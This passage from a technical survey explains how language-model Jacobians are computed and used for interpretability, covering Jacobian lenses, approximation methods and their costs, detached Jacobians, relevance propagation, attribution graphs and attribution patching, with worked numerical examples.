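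∂Gᵢ/∂h_{ℓ,t} = Σ_{t′≥t} ∂z_{t′,i}/∂h_{ℓ,t}.

The right-hand side is row i of the Jacobian from layer ℓ and position t, summed over all the positions that t can affect. The backward pass goes through every layer, so it produces this row for every layer and source position at once. Averaging over t then gives row i of one matrix per layer. For our model, this takes 8,192 passes per prompt, whatever the prompt's length, and about 8.2 million for 1,000 prompts. This saves computation but loses the Jacobians for individual pairs of positions, since each pass returns only their sum.

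Anthropic's pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes a shortcut by running one backward pass per output coordinate, with a 1 in that coordinate at every position. The documentation of the released code, *jacobian-lens*, describes the result as a sum over target positions followed by an average over source positions. For a prompt of T tokens, this is (T + 1)/2 times the mean over all pairs, but the normalisation before the unembedding cancels the factor. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an independent implementation, compared the shortcut with a Jacobian computed by brute force and found a difference of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Its author had earlier made four mistakes that produced plausible numbers. One was recording the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, which still gave a cosine of 0.96 with a published lens.

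With prompts of 128 tokens, the length Anthropic used, 8.2 million passes require backpropagating through about a billion tokens. For our 64-billion-parameter model, this takes about 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations, or 94 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Doubling the width at a fixed number of layers doubles the number of passes and roughly quadruples the computation in each, so the total rises about eightfold. Timings in *JLence*, a reproduction on an Apple M3 Max, are consistent with this scaling. The full averaged Jacobian took about 90 seconds for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 13 minutes for the 7B version. This is nearly a ninefold increase, compared with the roughly elevenfold increase predicted from the models' widths and parameter counts.

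The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer prompts. Anthropic's researchers found that ten prompts were enough to beat two older methods of reading activations, and according to their code's documentation, about 100 is usable. On GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same accuracy.

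### Computing only part of the matrix

A single backward pass per prompt gives Jᵀu, the direction that most raises one token's score. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses such a pass to measure how much every input position influences a chosen output direction. *DV-Lens* (2026) also reduces the number of passes needed for groups of concepts. If r perpendicular directions span the output vectors for all the concepts, r passes per prompt are enough, and matrix multiplication then gives the direction for any concept in the group. Apart from rounding, these results are exact for the prompts used. For a whole vocabulary, computing the full matrix takes fewer passes, since it needs 8,192 and separate passes for 128,000 tokens would be more than 15 times as many.

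#### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the top singular vector by alternating forward-mode and reverse-mode passes. It starts with a random unit vector v, computes J v in forward mode, and then computes Jᵀ(J v) in reverse mode. It rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th right singular vector by σᵢ², so the part with the largest singular value comes to dominate.

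In the two-variable example, the squared singular values are 45 and 5. The vector (1, 0) contains equal parts of both singular directions. After one round, the unwanted part is one ninth the size of the wanted part, and J stretches the new vector by a factor of 6.67, compared with the true maximum of 6.71. In exact arithmetic, this estimate never exceeds the true maximum.

Each round multiplies the ratio of the unwanted part to the wanted part by (σ₂/σ₁)², so progress is slow when the two largest singular values are close. If σ₂ is 99 per cent of σ₁, the ratio is still 82 per cent of its starting value after ten rounds. The estimate of σ₁ could be within 1 per cent by then, while the vector is still a mixture of two directions. The accuracy of the singular value would mislead someone trying to interpret the vector.

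#### Randomised SVD

Randomised singular value decomposition finds the top k pairs of directions together:

1. Draw k + p random vectors, where p is a small margin such as 10, and multiply each by J in forward mode.
2. Turn the results into perpendicular unit vectors, and make these the columns of a matrix Q. They lean towards the output directions with large singular values.
3. Run a backward pass from each column of Q to get QᵀJ, which has only k + p rows.
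4. Decompose this small matrix in the ordinary way, and multiply its left singular vectors by Q.

For k = 100 and p = 10, this takes 220 passes instead of 8,192. Error here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the difference between J and its approximation. With Gaussian random vectors, the expected error of the approximation QQᵀJ is at most √(1 + k/(p − 1)) times that of the best approximation with k pairs, or about 3.5 times here. Extra rounds of power iteration bring this factor closer to 1, but they can't recover what the best approximation leaves out.

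The method works well if the singular values it leaves out are small. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* computed exact Jacobians and kept only the top 100 singular values of each, because the rest might be noise. But *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that, on GPT-2 medium, capturing 90 per cent of the variance in an averaged Jacobian's spectrum took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions. Any approximation with 100 singular values would therefore miss more than 10 per cent of the variance, an error of more than 32 per cent of the matrix's size.

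#### Random projections

A Hutchinson-type estimate covers the whole matrix with fewer passes than it has rows. Draw a random vector w whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A backward pass gives wᵀJ, and multiplying by w gives the matrix w(wᵀJ). Its average over many draws is J, because the average of wwᵀ is the identity. With k Gaussian draws and width d, the typical error relative to the size of J is

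√((d + 1)/k).

The error is large when k is much smaller than d. *jspace-lenses*, a release of fitted lenses, includes one for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, fitted with 32 random projections and 1,000 prompts. For a single prompt, the formula gives an error about 11 times the size of the matrix. If the code drew new vectors for every prompt, the error in the average would be about 36 per cent, or more if the prompts' Jacobians differ. The release does not include an error figure.

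The errors in individual word scores can be much smaller, because the noise spreads over 4,096 coordinates. For a token whose unembedding row has a cosine of 0.1 with J h, where h is the activation being read, the score would be off by about 6 per cent. But the same 32,000 passes could instead compute exact Jacobians for about eight prompts. Since exact Jacobians from ten prompts already work well on Claude, random projections may not be the better use of the passes.

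#### Finite differences

The last method approximates Jv without computing derivatives. It runs the model twice, with the activation shifted by +εv and by −εv, then subtracts the second output from the first and divides by 2ε. A smaller ε reduces the truncation error, which scales as ε², but increases the rounding error, which scales as 1/ε, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels most of their accurate digits.

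*JLence* used finite differences to check Jacobians on four models and found differences of 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. On Gemma-2-9B the step had to be fairly large, because the error at 32-bit precision rose from 0.5 per cent at ε = 0.1 to 7 per cent at 0.01 and 33 per cent at 0.001. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, used 64-bit precision for its check and got a maximum relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Such a check can catch faulty derivative code, but it doesn't test how well the linear approximation holds over longer steps.

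### Memory, precision and access

Training software normally discards the stored activations after one backward pass. A Jacobian computation reuses them thousands of times, so it must keep or recompute them. For our 80-layer model, the residual stream alone takes 168 MB for a 128-token prompt at 16 bits. The released code copies the prompt so that one pass can process several output coordinates in parallel. With 64 copies, the residual stream takes 10.7 GB, and the activations inside attention and the MLPs add more. The running averages, one matrix per layer at 32 bits, take another 21 GB. *JLence* reports running out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. Gemma-2-9B takes about 34 GB at 32 bits, and the system stopped the program unless the text for averaging was limited to about 128 tokens.

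Half precision saves memory but adds rounding error. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, built modified Jacobians that should reproduce a model's output exactly, so any mismatch comes from rounding. The mismatch was about one part in a million at 32 bits and one in a thousand at 16 bits. When Jacobians are averaged over prompts, the running total is more vulnerable to rounding than the individual passes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with about 0.4 per cent precision, once the total covers a few hundred similar prompts, the next prompt's contribution would be lost to rounding. Fitting code can avoid this by running the passes at 16 bits and adding the results at 32.

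Quantisation goes further and stores each weight in as few as 4 bits. Golden used it for a model with 70 billion parameters. Software can still differentiate with respect to activations, because the weights are constants in these derivatives. However, the result is the Jacobian of the quantised model, which may differ from that of the original. Rounding the activations themselves would be a bigger problem, because a rounding function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

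Fast attention code often doesn't support forward mode, because it fuses several operations into one routine that has a hand-written rule only for the backward pass. Two backward passes can also give J v. The first computes Jᵀw for a placeholder vector w. The result is linear in w, so differentiating its dot product with v with respect to w gives J v. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes its products this way, but the fused routines don't support differentiating the backward pass, so it used ordinary attention at 32 bits. Ordinary attention stores the full table of attention weights, whose size grows with the square of the text's length.

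All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Even finite differences require changing an activation in the middle of a run, which a service that returns only text or token probabilities doesn't allow. Outside researchers therefore can't compute these Jacobians for Claude, and Anthropic's released code is for models with public weights.

### Hardware and time in published fits

Several people have published the hardware and time they needed to fit a Jacobian lens. The table takes GPT-2 measurements from *Anthropic's J-Lens*, Qwen3.5-0.8B figures from *The Jacobian lens*, DeepSeek-Coder figures from a second collection named *jspace-lenses*, and Qwen3.6-27B figures from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026). It also includes figures from *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*. All the GPUs are Nvidia data-centre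 models.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 100 | 1 L4 GPU | 40 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 100 | laptop | about 11 hours |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 40 | Apple M4 laptop | about 9 minutes per prompt |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1,000 | 16 GH200 GPUs | about 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1,000 | 1 to 3 B200 GPUs | about 3 hours |
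| Inkling | about 950 billion | 250 | 16 H200 GPUs | 18.6 hours |

Fitting Qwen3-8B at nine layers took about 20 GPU-hours. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines, took about 300 GPU-hours for a quarter as many prompts. Its weights were stored at 4 bits, and each prompt needed 96 backward passes of 64 coordinates to cover the model's width of 6,144. Better software could probably reduce some of these times, because Anthropic describes its code as unoptimised and fitting GPT-2 medium used only 12 per cent of the GPU's peak speed.

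A fit can finish and still be inaccurate. For DeepSeek-Coder, the running average of the Jacobians was still changing by about 5 per cent at the end. If that figure is the change from adding the 40th and last prompt, that prompt's Jacobian differed from the average by about twice the size of the average. If the other prompts' Jacobians vary as much, the average could easily be off by 30 per cent.

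Whether a Jacobian lens is worth fitting also depends on how much text someone wants to read with it. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs no backward passes, and reports that fitting the lens took 18 and 44 times as long as setting up the alternative and reading the test texts with it. Once fitted, the lens needs less computation per activation. By the paper's formula, a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts for our 80-layer model would require less total computation than the alternative after about 100,000 texts. Researchers who follow a model through training would have to repeat the fit at every checkpoint.

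## Rewriting one forward pass as an exact linear map

A linear approximation normally adds the output at a chosen point to the Jacobian times the displacement from that point. Some functions don't need the first term, because the Jacobian times the input already equals the output. This depends on how the output changes when the whole input is scaled.

Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ:

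f(αx) = αᵏ f(x).

Differentiate both sides with respect to α and set α = 1. By the chain rule, the left side becomes J(x) x. The right side becomes k f(x), so

J(x) x = k f(x).

This is Euler's identity, and k is the function's degree. If scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, the degree is 1 and J(x) x = f(x). If scaling the input doesn't change the output, the degree is 0 and J(x) x = 0.

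A ReLU network has degree 1 if its layers have no biases, which are constants added to a layer's output. Scaling the input of a matrix multiplication by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The same is true of ReLU, because a positive factor doesn't change which entries are positive. For example, max(0, 2x − y) equals 5 at (3, 1). Its Jacobian there is (2, −1), and the Jacobian times the input is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, which is also 5. With a bias of 1 inside the ReLU, the output would be 6, but the Jacobian times the input would still be 5.

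RMSNorm has degree 0, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that models add to the divisor. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The Jacobian of this operation at (3, 4) has rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072). Multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0), as it should, because lengthening the vector doesn't change the output.

The ordinary Jacobian can't reproduce a language model's output. The first attention step works on normalised activations, so scaling all the embeddings doesn't change what attention adds to the residual stream. After that step, J(x) x therefore equals the embeddings alone, without any of attention's contribution.

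### Image denoisers without biases

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) first used the identity to solve a practical problem. The paper writes a ReLU denoiser as f(y) = A_y y + b_y, where y is the noisy image, A_y is the Jacobian at y, and b_y is the combined effect of all the biases. The b_y term was small at the noise levels used in training, but at higher levels it grew sharply and the denoising failed.

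"Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks" removed every additive constant from a denoising network and trained it on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network still performed at state-of-the-art levels when the noise was 90. Without the constants, its output for a noisy image y was exactly A_y y, where A_y is the network's Jacobian at y. Each output pixel was therefore a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with a row of A_y as the weights. In the plotted examples, the weights spread over uniform areas, stopped at edges, and covered a wider area when there was more noise, much like the weights of an adaptive filter designed by hand.

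Mohan and colleagues also computed singular values for ten natural images of 1,600 pixels each, with a noise level of 50. Most were close to zero, so the network discarded most directions. Left singular vectors with larger values contained visible features of the clean image, while those with values near zero looked like unstructured noise. The effective number of dimensions, measured as the sum of the squared singular values, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

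There is a statistical reason to expect meaningful directions here. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use the fact that the best possible denoiser, in terms of mean squared error, has the Jacobian

J(y) = Cov[x | y] / σ²,

where x is the clean image, σ is the noise level, and Cov[x | y] describes the remaining uncertainty about x once y is known. This matrix is symmetric, so its input and output directions coincide, and trained networks approximately share this property. The denoiser then multiplies the part of the image along each direction by a factor. In an idealised version, the factor is s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the size of the clean image's component along that direction. With noise of 50, a component of 100 gets a factor of 0.8 and a component of 10 gets a factor of 0.04.

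The directions were oscillating patterns that followed contours and filled uniform regions. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learned nearly the same function, so the directions don't seem to depend on the particular training images.

They partly reflect the network's architecture, though. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained denoisers on artificial families of images that vary in only a few ways. When the noise is small, the best denoiser would keep only the directions that stay within the family. The trained networks came close but also kept some oscillating patterns, which made the denoising worse. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of such patterns in convolutional diffusion models, but the transformer it examined didn't appear to favour them. So a person can recognise a singular vector even if the network didn't learn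 it from the data.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free approach to a more modern convolutional design. Golden, Sandler and York (2025) apply it to genetics in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*. In simulated data where they knew the true effect of each genetic variant, averaging the Jacobian over the test inputs accurately recovered the variants' separate effects. Averaging it over the possible combinations for each pair of variants also recovered the pairs' interactions. Golden and colleagues describe the exact method as replacing one nonlinear network with a large collection of linear models, one for each input of interest.

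### The detached Jacobian

Golden found a way to get an exact linear map from language models, even though they don't have degree 1 and most don't use ReLU. Golden later revised the work as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. The method writes every nonlinear step as A(x) x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. It then freezes A(x) at its value for the current text using a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it takes derivatives. The Jacobian computed this way is called the detached Jacobian, J⁺.

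1. In **normalisation**, Golden freezes the divisor. For the vector (3, 4), the frozen Jacobian is the identity matrix divided by 5, which gives the correct output of (0.6, 0.8).
2. **Gated activations** multiply a number by a smooth gate. For example, SiLU, also known as Swish, is x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Golden freezes the sigmoid. GELU has the same form with a different gate. In Llama 3, the MLP computes Swish(Wx) and multiplies it, entry by entry, by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. Here Golden freezes the whole of Swish(Wx).
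3. In **attention**, Golden freezes the weights and differentiates only through the linear projections that they add up, called values.

A stop-gradient affects derivatives but not the numbers in the forward pass, so the model's output doesn't change. With the gates, divisors and attention weights fixed, only matrix multiplications and additions remain. They combine into one matrix for each input token:

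y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the final activation from which the model predicts the next token. This requires linear layers without biases, which many open models have. (A bias in the part that computes attention weights would do no harm, because those weights are frozen, but a bias in the values would add a constant.)

The 16-bit and 32-bit errors mentioned earlier come from the first version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which tested models up to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The latest version covers Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models up to 14 billion parameters. At 64 bits, the paper reports a much smaller error, about 10⁻¹⁴ of the output's size, or only about 45 times the format's rounding unit. Because the error keeps shrinking as precision increases, it must come from rounding, so the reconstruction is exact. Multiplying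 the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings gave a result far from the output.

Computing the full set of matrices for Llama 3.2 3B on an eight-token text took about 10 seconds on one GPU. For longer texts, the paper uses an iterative method that finds only the leading singular vectors. This method handled up to 100 tokens with 16 singular vectors per token, and more than 400 tokens with one per token.

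### Exact at one input and wrong beside it

A single SiLU shows what this exactness does and doesn't provide. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The table compares the frozen slope with the true slope.

| | Slope at x = 2 | Slope times 2 | Prediction at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sigmoid | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.850 |
| True derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 1.871 |
| Actual SiLU | | 1.762 | 1.871 |

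The frozen slope reproduces the output at 2 but underestimates the change from 2 to 2.1 by 19 per cent. The true derivative predicts that change to within a quarter of a per cent, but we have to add the predicted change to the known output at 2 to get the new output. Simply multiplying the derivative by the input gives 2.182 for the output at 2, which is 24 per cent too high.

The frozen slope can even have the wrong sign. At x = −2 it is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091. Raising the input to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247, but the frozen slope implies a rise to −0.226. For ReLU the two slopes agree everywhere except at the kink, so a bias-free denoiser's linear map holds throughout the linear region containing the input. Golden and colleagues call such networks piecewise linear, but describe language models with frozen gates as only pointwise linear.

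Exact reconstruction also says very little about which matrix we have. Llama 3.2 3B has embeddings with 3,072 entries. For a text of one token, the requirement that a matrix turn x into y gives 3,072 equations for about 9.4 million unknown entries. One solution that needs no knowledge of the model's interior is

M = y xᵀ / ‖x‖².

This matrix reproduces y perfectly. It has a single nonzero singular value, with y as its output direction and x as its input direction.

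Golden argues that the detached Jacobian, unlike an arbitrary solution, follows the model's own computation. It contains the model's actual weights, along with the gates and attention weights used on that text, and it reproduces the output of every layer, every attention and MLP module, and the whole model. This is a good answer to the objection that the matrix is arbitrary, and it makes J⁺ a reasonable account of how the embeddings add up to the final activation, given everything that was frozen.

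The detached Jacobian, J⁺, is less useful for predicting how the model would respond to a different input. Golden states that it can be extremely different for a nearby input embedding, but argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and there is little reason to study the space between them. But if we ask why a model gave some answer about Marin, we usually want to know what it would have said about Oakland, which is also an actual token and whose embedding may be far from Marin's. Replacing Marin with Oakland can change the gates and the attention weights, which J⁺ holds fixed. As Golden acknowledges, one therefore has to compute a new detached Jacobian for every input.

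### What the singular vectors decode to

The detached Jacobians have very low rank. *Equivalent Linear Mappings* measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the other squared singular values sum to 1 per cent of the largest. These matrices are much closer to rank one than the averaged ordinary Jacobians of GPT-2 medium, although those start from an intermediate layer rather than the embeddings.

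To interpret a left singular vector, Golden multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For a right singular vector, he finds the most similar input embeddings. The main example is the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", for which Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading left singular vectors decode to "most", "first" and other plausible next words. The right singular vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the text.

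By itself this is weak evidence, because the matrix M would give much the same result. M's left singular vector is the final activation, which decodes to the predicted token, and its right singular vector is the embedding of the input token. The second and third singular vectors, which M doesn't have, are more informative.

For the phrase "The broken", Qwen 3's second left singular vector decodes to Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. For "Will break", Llama's decodes to words including "promises" and "confidentiality". According to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Qwen's lesser singular vectors decoded to related words from other languages for 38 of the 100 phrases and to fragments of words for 33. In 21 cases, the leading vectors of both models decoded to similar sets of common next words.

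Decoding also works layer by layer. For the Marin text in a Qwen 3 model, the tokens are unintelligible in the early layers. From about layer 25 they include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and in the later layers the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent. The same lists also contain "parliament", "Saddam" and "Elvis". Readers will notice the words that fit the text, so it would help to have people match lists to texts without knowing which belong together.

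The steering tests use the detached Jacobian in an unusual way. Golden computes J⁺ from the embeddings to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", then multiplies the embeddings of a different text by it. The activation at that layer becomes a weighted average of its normal value and this product:

λ f(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺(x_steer) x_new.

Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B normally described people beside a building. After steering, it described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to Arizona included a planned hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B's text included a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

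The paper calls these pilot results and takes them as support for the claim that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. They suggest that its output directions can influence later layers. But a nearly rank-one matrix sends almost any input along the same line, so multiplying by it is close to adding a fixed steering vector whose strength and sign depend on the new text. The tests would probably have worked about as well if J⁺ described the original computation badly, as long as its leading output direction represented the bridge.

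### Relevance propagation

Freezing nonlinear factors is older than the detached Jacobian. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides an output score among the inputs by working backwards through the network. It is designed to keep the total constant at each layer, so that the inputs' shares add up to the score. The natural shares of a sum such as z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, but nonlinear steps need special rules.

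The normalisation rule treats the divisor as a constant, as Golden does. The identity rule passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which is equivalent to replacing the function's derivative with its output divided by its input. For SiLU at x = 2, this ratio is 1.762/2 = 0.881, the same as the frozen sigmoid. When a network multiplies two activations, the half rule gives each factor half the relevance. Researchers usually implement these rules by modifying the backward pass and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input, so the computation takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

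A product of two factors that are each linear in the input has degree 2, so by Euler's identity, its gradient times the input is twice the output. Halving the gradient therefore recovers the output exactly. Golden also recovers the output, but by freezing one factor instead.

The difference matters in the MLPs of Llama-style models, which multiply SiLU(a) by b. Suppose a = 2 and b = 10, so the output is 17.6. Three different maps reproduce it exactly:

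| Treatment | Slope for a | Slope for b | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze SiLU(a) | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Freeze b and the sigmoid | 8.81 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Half rule | 4.40 | 0.88 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary derivative | 10.91 | 1.76 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 39.4 |

All three exact maps use the model's own numbers, so following the model's computation isn't enough to choose between them. Raising a to 2.1 raises the model's output by 1.09, but the maps give increases of 0, 0.88 and 0.44. In a real model, a and b are both linear functions of the same residual-stream vector, so the choice of rule can affect which input tokens a prediction is attributed to.

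The rules can still be useful. An ordinary derivative can be misleading over a large step, especially where a function saturates, and a frozen slope sometimes does better because it reflects a component's whole value, not only its local rate of change. For example, changing the input of SiLU from x = 2 to zero removes its entire output of 1.762. The frozen slope gives exactly this change, while the true derivative gives an estimate of 2.182. Which slope is more useful depends on the size of the change and has to be tested by experiment. Researchers have since used relevance rules to estimate the effect of replacing activations, more accurately than with plain gradients in some tests, and to build a variant of the Jacobian lens called the R-lens.

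### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Attribution graphs use frozen factors to trace how one interpretable feature affects another within a single forward pass. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that approximates their outputs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

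For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run. It also adds an error term at each layer and position to correct the transcoder's errors, so the resulting model reproduces the original output exactly. Only additions and fixed matrices remain between one feature and the next, so the number that determines whether a feature activates is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus a constant.

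For example, suppose a feature with activation 2 writes to the residual stream at the third token. A head at the seventh token attends to the third with a weight of 0.6, and a later feature at the seventh token receives 0.5 for each unit the head carries across. This path contributes 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 to the later feature's input. Adding up all such paths between the two features gives the strength of the arrow between them. One backward pass from the later feature, with stop-gradients on the frozen quantities, finds all its incoming arrows.

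Unlike the detached Jacobian, this method doesn't freeze the nonlinear step that turns a feature on or off. An arrow gives a contribution to that step's input. The graph is easier to read than a matrix of several million numbers, because its nodes are features that people have already tried to label. But the exact reconstruction depends partly on the error terms, which have no interpretation. If much of a prediction flows through them, the graph can reconstruct it exactly and still explain little of it.

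A more basic limitation of both attribution graphs and the detached Jacobian is that they don't explain why a head attended where it did. For example, a head might choose between two tokens with values of 10 and 0. If it divides its attention evenly, its output is 5, and raising the first token's score relative to the second's increases the output at a rate of 2.5 per unit. Freezing the attention weights makes this rate zero. In the saturated case from earlier, where the score difference is 6, the true rate is only about 0.025, so freezing hardly affects the Jacobian. But making the scores equal still roughly halves the output, from 9.975 to 5, while the frozen map shows no change.

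In some tasks, most of the computation goes into choosing where to attend. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question may have a head that attends to the correct option and copies its letter. With frozen attention, the graph can show that the letter B came from option B, but not how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations.

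One remedy is to decompose the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, each score is a dot product between a query from the attending position and a key from the attended one. If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum of terms for pairs of features, one from each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to add explanations of attention to the graphs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the softmax instead of freezing it. This attributes part of the output to the scores, but it relies on a first-order expansion of the softmax, which can be inaccurate for large changes in the scores when attention saturates.

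## Linear predictions compared with measured effects

To test how well a gradient predicts the effect of changing an activation, researchers make the change and measure how much the output changes. They usually use activation patching, in which they run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, then repeat one run with a single activation copied from the other. The later layers recompute from the copied activation. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the resulting change in output without the extra run.

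Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates both with GPT-2 Small, which continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The measured output is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If copying an activation from the first run into the second restores most of the preference for "Mary", that activation carries enough information about the giver to change the answer. Many of the comparisons use this task, known as indirect object identification.

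Let a be the activation in the run that the researchers change, a + δ its replacement, and M the output as a function of that activation. The measured effect and the prediction are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) and Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

When M is a weighted sum of the entries of the final activation, with fixed weights u, the prediction equals uᵀJδ, where J is the Jacobian from the patched activation to the final one and δ is the difference between two activations that real texts produce. Comparing the prediction with the measured effect therefore tests how well an ordinary Jacobian, computed at one input, predicts the effect of replacing one of these activations with the other.

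Measuring each effect takes a separate forward pass. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every activation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended it for finding candidates, which researchers can then check with real patches.

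### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ran the first systematic test, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by the absolute size of the estimate, patched them in that order, and counted how many passes it took to confirm the components with the largest true effects. A component with a large estimate but a small effect adds only one unnecessary patch, whereas the researchers reach a component with a large effect but a tiny estimate only after patching nearly everything else.

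Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. The first is saturated attention, where the gradient with respect to a head's queries and keys is almost zero even when the replacement would move the head's attention to a different token. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights with the new query or key and applying the gradient only from the weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

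The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, it is off by 10 per cent, but the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To correct this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. If the indirect effect in the example passes through a single layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and the average rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. This is still too low, but it moves the component up the ranking. Among the worst misses that this method corrected in Pythia-12B, two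 neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. A third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain that miss.

Attribution patching found the important components with fewer passes than every alternative in the study, and the fixes improved it further. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated text. The fix for cancellation helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because whether effects cancel depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested only whether the estimates ranked components correctly, and they say they have no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the measured ones.

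### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had earlier proposed a method that copes with saturation, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the displacement:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at several points on the line. For the saturated head discussed earlier, whose score difference falls from 6 to 0, the gradient at the start accounts for almost none of the true change of −0.498. Averaging the gradients at differences of 5, 3 and 1, then multiplying by the change of −6, gives −0.497.

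For a differentiable function, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends the method to intermediate layers, so it can be applied to patching. If the path runs from the old activation to the new one, the attributions of the activation's entries add up to the measured effect, apart from the error from approximating the integral with a finite number of points.

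Completeness fixes the total attribution but allows many ways to divide it among the inputs. Take f(x, y) = xy at (3, 2), where the output is 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), x and y get 3 each. With a baseline of (3, 0), where the output is also zero, y gets all 6. For image classifiers, people often use a black image as the baseline, but *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open question. In patching, the second prompt supplies the baseline, so choosing a different prompt can also change the attributions.

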